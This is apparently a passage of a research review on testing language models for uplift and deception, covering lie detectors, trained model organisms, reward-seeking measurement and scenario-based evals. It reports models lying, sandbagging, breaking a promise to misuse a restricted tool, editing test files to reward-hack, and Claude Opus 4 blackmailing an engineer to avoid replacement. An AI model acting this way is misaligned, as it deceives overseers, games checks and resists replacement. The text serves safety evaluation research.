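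The highest possible ratio depends on how many people succeed unaided. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the people without models succeeded at growing cells, so U could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. A limit of 5 can work only where few people succeed unaided. Studies also report their results in different units. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the *odds* of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If 20% of the control group had succeeded, that would mean 54% with the model, or a U of only 2.7.

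In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set their uplift threshold before collecting data. To test an unreleased model, the researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts draft hypothetical attack plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of a measure's range, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one.

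| Domain | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows are almost identical on instruction quality but differ on uplift, so no threshold on instruction quality could have separated them. Amazon then added training against the radiological problem and updated its content filter, and the model passed a retest. The versions before and after these changes are a useful pair for testing the product as people will use it, but a poor one for testing knowledge, since the changes may only have made the model less willing to help or blocked its answers.

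In the revision half of the study, people wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the second day of work. Tests on models avoid this flaw because a tester can start the model fresh for each condition and run the conditions in either order, while people remember what they did the day before.

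Gupta and colleagues also corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, which reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for safety trials, with lenient corrections, at least 95% power to detect the smallest worrying effect, and no claim of safety from a non-significant result unless the data rule that effect out. By the usual approximate formula, detecting a fivefold rise from a 6.6% success rate with 95% power takes about 53 people per group, and the laboratory trial had more than that. Detecting a 1.4-fold rise would take about 2,700 per group.

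Some recent trials compare two models rather than a model with no model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with Beam than with Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection used the result as one input to its risk assessment, though the trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Such trials measure what a new model adds to the models people already have, so they can't show whether the older model was an on-case.

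Trials take months, and new models arrive faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a regression that predicts U from benchmark scores and saving new trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. With a single benchmark, the threshold would be the score at which the fitted line reaches the chosen limit:

threshold = (limit on U − intercept) / slope

Each point on that line requires a whole trial, and for laboratory work the best estimate of uplift so far is about 1.4-fold. A threshold for fivefold uplift would lie far beyond the data, where small errors in the slope become large errors in the threshold. The line needs a point from at least one model that has clearly helped novices in a laboratory, and the mid-2025 trial did not provide one.

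## Models instructed or trained to deceive

The filtered, fine-tuned and tool-limited models described so far differ in what they can do, which a tester can check by marking their answers. Deception is harder to switch on because it also depends on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues count a model as lying only if it makes a false statement that it believes to be false.

A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might output "green" as a reflex. All three models give the same answer, but only the lying one is a positive example for a lie detector.

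A tester who labels all three as liars will misjudge the detector. If 30 of 100 supposed lies are really reflexes, a perfect detector will flag only the other 70. Its measured sensitivity will be 70% and its balanced accuracy 0.85, even with no false alarms. The tester might then lower the threshold to catch the missing 30, which would make the detector worse.

### Reflexes, bluffs and performances

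Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want to detect *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This is a narrower target than lying. They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone who couldn't be fooled.

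A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. A tester can check this by varying what Alice seems to know. If the model gives the same wrong answer to an Alice who has just stated the right one, it is probably responding to her name rather than trying to mislead her.

Testers can avoid fine-tuning by instructing a model to lie or putting it in a situation that encourages lying. Smith and colleagues show that labels obtained this way can also be wrong. One scenario in MASK, the benchmark on which xAI once set its 50% dishonesty threshold, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that every document was safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but saying false things while playing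 a role isn't lying.

When the researchers asked directly, Google's Gemini models rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question may have caused the suspicion, so this doesn't prove that the model was acting when it answered the MASK prompts. Still, acting may account for an unknown part of a MASK dishonesty rate, which is another reason to doubt a threshold of 50%.

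A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get the model to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A Gemini model that says "I am Qwen" under the first prompt may therefore be sincerely mistaken, although a tester who knows what it says under other prompts would conclude that it was lying.

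In other cases, the model may just be following awkward instructions. A user told Gemma 3 27B to answer a question about viruses with a single letter and said that the right answer would help create a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter but then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which suggests that it was not trying to deceive the user.

That question came from an early version of Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025 and have since revised. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the basic rule is that a reply is a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answers correctly. In the "harm-pressure" settings, the model receives a harmful request and counts as lying if it denies knowing the answer or chooses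 a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.

The labels in the second of these settings also depend on the answer key of WMDP, the quiz on hazardous knowledge that supplies the questions. If the key is wrong, a model that switches to the correct answer under pressure is labelled as lying. Cooney and colleagues checked the key using a model that doesn't refuse such questions. It flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong official answer, 8% as having several defensible answers and 2% as having none. The researchers found a comparably high error rate when they checked some questions by hand. In the harm-pressure data for Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled as honest.

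I doubt that errors are this common throughout WMDP. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, the largest Llama model scored about 85% on the biology questions, which would be very hard if nearly a third of their answers were wrong or ambiguous. The checking model may be too critical, or most of the errors may be in other subjects.

### Proving that a model believes something

Labelling a model's statements as lies is circular, because it requires establishing what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Smith and colleagues explain why beliefs are harder to establish in language models than in animals. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A chatbot also does little except talk, so there may be no actions to check its words against.

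Cooney and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief. A tester can look at what the model says and does in other situations, try to read the belief from its activations, or argue from how the model acquired it, such as from a widely known fact that appears throughout its training data. They consider none of these sufficient alone. A model may show a belief in one conversation but not in another, as the Qwen example suggests. Training the belief into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because the tester still has to check whether the training worked.

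The most direct evidence of deception comes from models that write out their reasoning before answering. If a model writes that it knows something and should deny it, the label "deceptive" is fairly safe. However, a model that deceives without writing down its intention would get the label "honest". A threshold based on such labels would suit only deception that models put into words, and Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may learn not to write down their intention to deceive.

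The circularity tends to make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the lies that testers can verify score between 0.6 and 0.9, while those they can't verify score between 0.3 and 0.6. Only the verifiable lies will enter the calibration set. If honest replies score below 0.5, a threshold of 0.55 will look perfect on that set but miss most of the other lies. The bias should be smaller if the tester verifies lies using information the detector doesn't receive, for example by checking the written reasoning and then giving the detector only the final answer.

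### Bloom's ten quirks

A test of behaviour measures only what the model does, so it avoids the question of what the model believes. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds such tests automatically. The tester describes a behaviour, and a model invents scenarios that might bring it out and plays the user in each. Another model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The "elicitation rate" is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

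To check that Bloom measures what it should, the team used system prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 one of ten quirks, such as growing steadily peppier or encouraging users to form an emotional bond. They ran 50 conversations with each quirky model and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and repeated the test three times. Neither the simulated user nor the judge could see the system prompt. The two versions' scores separated clearly for nine of the ten quirks.

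The tenth quirk was self-promotion. When the team read the transcripts, it found that the unaltered model already promoted itself about as often as the prompted one. The supposed off-case therefore had the quirk too, and the test correctly scored the two alike. Someone who had looked only at the scores might have discarded a good test, so an unaltered model needs a manipulation check as much as an altered one does.

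Bloom's threshold of 7 determines which conversations show the behaviour. To classify a model, a tester would need a second threshold, on the elicitation rate, which the validation doesn't provide. With 50 conversations, an elicitation rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only a fairly wide gap between models would be useful.

Scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts and agreed most closely at the two ends of the scale. Scenarios with average scores near the middle of the scale also varied most when the team repeated them. Conversations near the threshold are therefore most likely to get a different verdict from a person or on another run.

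The gap also depends on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the gap in average scores for the peppy quirk was about one point, compared with about six with the other models tried. A threshold set with one simulated user might therefore fail with another, even if the tested model and the judge stayed the same.

### Trained behaviour and unproven beliefs

System prompts are easy to write, but a dangerous model would more likely have learned to deceive during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms (models deliberately given an unwanted trait) for *AuditBench*, to test whether auditors could discover trained behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to act as "PRISM-4", a fictional model from a fictional company, Nexus Research. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's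 interests.

The team trained each behaviour into the models in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. The team then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, giving four versions of each behaviour. Every version showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did. For this check, the team counted a response as showing the behaviour if it scored at least 5 out of 10, a lower threshold than Bloom's 7.

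This shows that the training changed what the models do, but not that the models know what they are doing. *on model organisms 1*, a post about the history of the term "model organism", distinguishes studying a model with a specific intervention from studying one with a specific property. AuditBench's models certainly have the intervention, but a tester calibrating a lie detector needs models with the property.

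Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms with downloadable weights. In their view, none comes with strong enough evidence of belief to support high-confidence claims about a lie detector:

| Family | What the models do | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | Perform badly without a password | Behaviour only |
| Sandbagging auditing game | Perform badly without a password, with other trained behaviours as distractions | Behaviour only |
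| AuditBench | Show and deny one of 14 behaviours | Behaviour only |
| Taboo | Hint at a secret word but never say it | The word never appears in the training data |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction but deny being able to decode it | The decoded instruction never appears in the training data |
| Soft-Trigger | Underperform when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | The test phrases never appear in the training data |
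| Gender Secret | Assume the user's gender but deny knowing it | The assumption carries over to new questions |

The evidence for the Taboo, Secret Side Constraint and Soft-Trigger models rules out simple memorisation, but these models could still have learned a pattern without any belief behind it. The evidence is strongest for Gender Secret, but the original version trained to treat users as female still assumed the user was male in 23% of new tests.

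Sheshadri and colleagues argue that their models seemed to know about their hidden behaviour, because the models often revealed it before being trained not to confess. But Cooney and colleagues found that the unaltered Llama 3.3 70B confesses to things nobody trained into it. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two unaltered Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

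The two kinds of confession aren't quite the same. Llama answered yes-or-no questions, some of which it may have got wrong by guessing. An AuditBench model had to describe its hidden behaviour in reply to a prompt that didn't mention it, which is much harder to do by chance. But a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 could also repeat their contents without connecting them to its own behaviour. The document-trained models did confess more readily than those trained on conversations.

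### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues trained their own model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both write out their reasoning. They used seven hidden behaviours: four from AuditBench, a belief that the user is female, a belief that the user is male, and deliberately failing mathematics questions in English. One of the 14 combinations of model and behaviour didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13 organisms.

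For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt that told the model what to do, what to think and what to deny. They ran the original model with this prompt on about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections to the responses, and fine-tuned the model on them with the system prompt removed. The fine-tuned model behaves as if it still had the instructions.

One of the models trained to believe that the user is female was asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner" into French. It reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form, "je suis allée". When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

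The researchers kept only replies where the reasoning clearly showed the belief. They had also trained the models on written reasoning, so the models might have learned to write such thoughts without being guided by them. As a further check, the researchers asked new questions in which the belief mattered only indirectly. The Qwen 3.5 models acted on their gender belief in 60% of these cases, the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%, and the male version from Liars' Bench in 49%. The models that failed at mathematics reasoned about failing on 94% of new problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

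A score below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the belief is weak, since a model can often answer well without mentioning gender. But these percentages also don't show that the belief was active in any particular lie, so the label still depends on the written reasoning.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

The researchers then tried four lie detectors on these models and on the trivia lies they had obtained with system prompts:

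- The Apollo probe is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe, with its threshold calculated correctly.
- The follow-up probe reads the activations when the model answers a further question, "did you lie in the last message?" Its training examples include liars who confess and liars who double down, so it can't rely on the answer alone.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply and looks for a pattern in how probable the model finds each answer.
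- The judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the written reasoning and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

The unrelated-questions method comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) and relies on the fact that a model that has just lied tends to keep lying. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying, so it wasn't just detecting errors. But the method can miss a model that lied once and won't lie again, and a model with one secret may be such a case.

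These are the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score is high partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which the judge could read. On prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, the judge scored only 0.53.

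The drop for the other three detectors may mean that they no longer rank lies above honest replies, or only that their thresholds are badly placed. Comparing balanced accuracy with AUROC helps to tell the two apart. If the scores of lies and honest replies form bell curves with the same spread, the best possible threshold gives

best balanced accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. On prompted lies, the formula gives 0.83, 0.79 and 0.85 for the three detectors, in the order of the table. Their actual scores were 0.85, 0.81 and 0.85, so the approximation is decent and the thresholds were close to the best available.

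On trained lies, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The follow-up probe nearly reaches this, at 0.65. The Apollo probe has the same AUROC but scores only 0.52, so most of the difference probably comes from their thresholds. For the unrelated questions, the formula gives only about 0.59, so moving the threshold would help much less.

All three thresholds were set using answers to everyday instructions. For the follow-up probe, the researchers also asked the "did you lie?" question after each answer, which made these off-cases more like the conversations the probe would later classify. That may be why its threshold held up better. Even with the best possible threshold, the Apollo probe would still be wrong about a third of the time, with lies and honest replies weighted equally.

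To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the original gender instructions to an unaltered Qwen 3.5 27B as a system prompt, which produced the same kind of lie without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe still scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, so neither method can detect this kind of lie at its usual threshold, whether the lie is prompted or trained. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning did cause its drop.

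Cooney and colleagues also tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. It isn't clear whether the same holds for trained lies, because all 13 organisms come from two closely related models of the same size. No one trained these organisms to evade the detectors either, though a developer's training might accidentally teach a model to do so.

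The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not have that goal, with 95% confidence". They think a detector could plausibly give an auditor one clue among many. For that purpose, the tester may not need to prove that the model holds a particular belief. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could still help, and a model organism that reliably misbehaves would be a good enough positive case for it.

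### Side effects of training an organism

Training a model to deceive can also change it in other ways, and a test may detect those changes instead of the deception. In AuditBench, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of sampled transcripts, almost always in models given one of the two kinds of training against confession. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs for that method had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been.

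Before the team corrected the data, a program that only looked for invented user messages could have identified many of the deceptive models without measuring deception. After the correction, the team retrained the affected models and reran its experiments. In the worst model, the rate of invented messages on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. On average, three retrained models kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes went off topic or made up facts about PRISM-4.

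Model organisms can also leak their training data. AuditBench includes smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B. The document-trained versions mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2% of 18,584 completions when run without their usual system prompt. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as documented fact. A model that had developed a secret aim by itself wouldn't have been trained on documents describing it, so an auditing tool that finds such leaks may look far more useful than it is.

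One of the Qwen versions also used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. AuditBench trained the Qwen models in a format without reasoning, which probably explains this fault. The benchmark's main results come from the larger Llama models, so this fault doesn't affect them. How much such damage matters also depends on what the model is used for. A model with an exaggerated quirk can be fine for studying how bad behaviour spreads from one subject to another, but it is a poor on-case for setting a threshold because it makes the gap between the on-case and the off-case look too wide.

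Model organisms that show a behaviour equally strongly can still differ in how easily it is detected. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to install three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that most models with a given quirk showed it about equally often, then used four techniques to try to discover the quirk from the models' activations. Success varied greatly with the training method, and no method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's ordinary training, and harder still when a second model had learned them from the first one's replies.

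A threshold for such a technique therefore depends partly on how the tester made the on-cases. AuditBench shows the same problem at a larger scale. Its automated investigator, averaged over all its tools, identified the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. A tester should use on-cases from several training methods and check the threshold on a method not used to set it.

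Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking an organism's general knowledge, its conversation, its written reasoning and its activations against the original model's. Two of the organisms they examined gave false cake-baking advice equally often, in 71% of cases, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Learning from pairs of better and worse answers did less damage than copying example answers. They also suggest moving the finished organism part of the way back towards the original:

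new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong. Smaller values of q weakened the bias too much, but brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to those of the original model. A tester could use the same method to make a series of models that show a behaviour to different degrees, if a separate check confirmed how strongly each one showed it.

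Side effects of training may make a behaviour easier or harder to detect. Among Wang and colleagues' organisms with a racial bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy showed more of the bias in their activations (a rank correlation of 0.49), but among those with a gender bias, the ones that kept more of their conversational quality showed less (−0.40). A tester can't correct for the damage by moving the threshold a fixed distance, because the direction of the error may vary between behaviours. A sham organism, trained by the same method on harmless material, would at least show how the training itself affects a detector's scores.

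## Changing a model's beliefs or motives to reveal deception

A tester can also change a model's reasons for acting on its dispositions while leaving the dispositions themselves unchanged. A model that is honest only because it expects honesty to score well should start to lie if it comes to believe that lying scores better, while a model that is honest for other reasons should stay honest. The tester runs the same model under each belief about which behaviour scores better, and the change in behaviour measures how much its honesty depends on that belief.

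This approach doesn't require training a model to lie and then proving that it knows it is lying. However, the switch has to change one belief and nothing else that affects the behaviour.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to measure *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it thinks its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, for example during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

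The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists in one compact line (a "comprehension"). Another 4,600 documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring an explicit loop. The researchers trained one copy of a model on both sets and a second copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same coding tasks without mentioning any preference.

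gap = share of answers with comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

In both conditions, leadership and the grader prefer opposite styles. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Neither style is more correct, so the model has little other reason to switch.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models behave, because a model might imitate the behaviour described. The researchers also matched the sizes of the document sets to within about 500 tokens out of 10 million. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents for and against reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score), but one set had 149.9 million tokens and the other 92.3 million. The imbalance may not have mattered much, since most of the change in behaviour came within the first 64 training steps, but matching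 the sizes removes that uncertainty.

Højmark and colleagues needed two parties with conflicting preferences because a model's belief about what one party wants can change its belief about what another wants. In their first attempts, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU regulation favoured comprehensions, reasoned that leadership would want to comply, and switched to comprehensions, so it would have looked like a model that cares about EU law.

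### Tests on models with known aims

To validate the method, the researchers trained one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. When the grader's preference conflicted with users', for example, the grader-pleasing version showed a gap of 81 percentage points.

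The user-pleasing version did worse on the other three sets of coding tasks, where it slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to the version's training rather than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training weakened that preference without eliminating it. This explanation is reasonable, but a tester who used a gap of zero as the threshold would still have misclassified the model.

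The researchers also tried the method on two reward-hacking models that they had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded these models for passing coding tests, and the models had learned to edit the test files. The figures below are average gaps in favour of the grader on the short Python tasks.

| Base model | Original | Trained to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
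| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The gap grew in both models, but no single threshold separates the reward hackers from the originals, because the Kimi reward hacker scores lower than the unaltered gpt-oss-120b. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company. Højmark and colleagues therefore give more weight to changes within a model family than to comparisons between families.

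### A promise that depends on the grader

The researchers then applied the method to honesty, using checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the released o3. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

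In the test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a coding task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

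Each percentage comes from about 300 runs of a single fine-tuned copy, which gives the 16-point difference a margin of error of about 7 points. When the researchers repeated the training five times on a smaller model with reshuffled documents, the results varied by only 4 to 6 points, although the document sets overlapped heavily. The difference at the early checkpoint is therefore probably real, but much smaller than at the late checkpoint. A second test, which pressures the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

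In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader only runs tests on the code, and called its own plan "explicit deception". The model clearly lied in that case, but the 87% counts every broken promise, including any the model meant to keep when it made them, so it isn't a rate of proven lies.

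### Why not compare with the unaltered model?

At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the original model, even though one of them had just learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. The researchers suspect that training on thousands of documents about honesty made both copies think more about keeping promises, regardless of who the documents said valued honesty.

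Invented numbers show why this doesn't spoil the comparison between the copies. Suppose the original breaks its promise 70% of the time, the subject of the documents lowers this by 38 points, and the belief about the grader moves it 8 points up or down:

grader rewards finishing: 70 − 38 + 8 = 40%

grader rewards honesty: 70 − 38 − 8 = 24%

The 38 points cancel when the tester subtracts one copy's rate from the other's, leaving the 16 points due to the belief. If the tester instead compared the first copy with the original, the rate would fall by 30 points, which would wrongly suggest that learning dishonesty pays made the model more honest. Each copy in effect serves as the sham intervention for the other. However, the side effect cancels only if it is the same size in both copies, and it would have hidden the difference if it had pushed both rates close to zero.

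At the late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing the task had a rate close to the original's. The original may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded finishing, or the belief may have raised the rate while the subject of the documents lowered it again. Comparing the copy with the original can't separate these explanations.

### Whether the beliefs took hold

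As a manipulation check, the researchers asked the trained copies which party preferred which style. Copies of the original gpt-oss-120b answered correctly at least 78% of the time for every pair of parties. But the leadership-pleasing version, trained on documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions and leadership favoured loops, gave the right answer about EU law only 27% of the time. When trained on the EU documents alone, it was right every time.

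Some of the model's wrong answers explain the difference. In these, it recalled both preferences correctly, considered what leadership would want it to say, and gave leadership's preference. The manipulation check was partly measuring the disposition under study, so a low score didn't prove that the training had failed.

A high score doesn't prove that the belief will affect behaviour either. The model recalled the implanted beliefs less reliably in some tasks than in direct questions, so a gap of zero could mean that it isn't motivated by the grader or that it didn't recall what it had learned. The late o3 checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in its reasoning more often than the early one, which might by itself explain its larger gaps on coding style. The researchers therefore repeated that analysis using only replies in which the model recalled the claims correctly. The average gap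 was still larger for the late checkpoint, but on the ten tasks they had added for the o3 checkpoints, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's replies.

The team also searched about 80,000 replies for signs that a model suspected the beliefs were planted, and found one. This search could only find doubts that the model wrote down. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expected that false documents might stop working on more capable models, and thought developers could probably already train models to notice them.

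### Stating the belief in the prompt

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers would take much less work, and Højmark and colleagues tried this too. Both o3 checkpoints shifted towards the stated preference, but the size of the shift depended on where the statement appeared. When it was in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps, the reverse of the result from the documents. When it was in the user's message, the late checkpoint had the larger gap in one comparison, and the two were about equal in the other.

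With the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 sided with the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. Adding a one-line tag that tends to make models consider whether they are being tested reversed both gaps, to −9 and −5.

They think the most likely cause is that a capable model recognises the stated conflict as a test and reasons about what the tester wants. In one transcript, GPT-5.5's reasoning raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a trap. The late o3 checkpoint followed ordinary instructions less well than the early one, which would also have shrunk its gaps.

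### Taking the motive out of a scenario

Other tests place a model in a scenario that gives it a reason to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to find out whether apes can learn language, and urges researchers to rely less on anecdotes and use proper control conditions. The obvious control is the same scenario without the reason to deceive.

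Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 1,532 such pairs for *DecepEval*. In one task, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and the test is whether the agent claims to have downloaded it anyway. The neutral version contains only routine requirements. The other adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to avoid checks or a conflict between goals, while the facts, files and tools stay the same. Claude Fable 5 judged the results and agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers on 97 of 100 examples.

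Across nine models and three families of tasks, the added motive raised the deception rate by an average of 42 points. These are the rates for three of the models on long tasks with several stages:

| Model | Neutral version | With a motive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58% | 83% | 25 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 48% | 46 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 3% | Over 99% | 97 points |

Opus 5 had the smallest difference of the nine models on these tasks, so a tester who looked only at the difference would rank it most robust. It also deceived most often in the neutral version. Sol's difference was nearly twice as large, but it deceived less often with a motive than Opus 5 did without one.

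Making the motive stronger doesn't always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues added pressure, conflict and opportunity to tool-use tasks that already contained an incentive, Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of its replies included safety warnings, so the model had probably detected a problem with the request. The most tempting scenario was therefore a much worse on-case than the original tasks, though the experiment covered only one model and one order of adding motives.

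### Blackmail with and without a conflict of values

In an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report that the model often threatened to reveal the affair. It made this threat more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, but it still attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the replacement shared its values and was more capable.

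The change removed the conflict of values but not the threat of replacement, and the system prompt still told the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, so this result doesn't show that the model resorts to blackmail without a motive. A proper off-case would remove that threat as well. Running all four combinations, with the threat and the value conflict each present or absent, would show how much each contributes, as in the earlier comparison of knowledge and tools.

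Newer Claude models can't be compared this way on the original test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes blackmail as one of several problems Anthropic found in the Claude 4 family. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test, so removing the motive can't lower their scores.

The zeros may reflect a real improvement, but the training included stories in which AI characters face similar dilemmas and choose well, so the test situation is no longer unfamiliar. A follow-up post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes other failures in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or coached a person standing in for them. Testers could build new pairs from cases like these.

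### When the behaviour continues without a motive

Opus 5's 58% rate in the neutral version of the long tasks may include honest mistakes. These tasks introduce new facts partway through, and an agent that overlooks one may leave a false record without trying to mislead anyone. Xu and colleagues checked that the relevant evidence could reach the agent, but this doesn't show that the agent took it into account.

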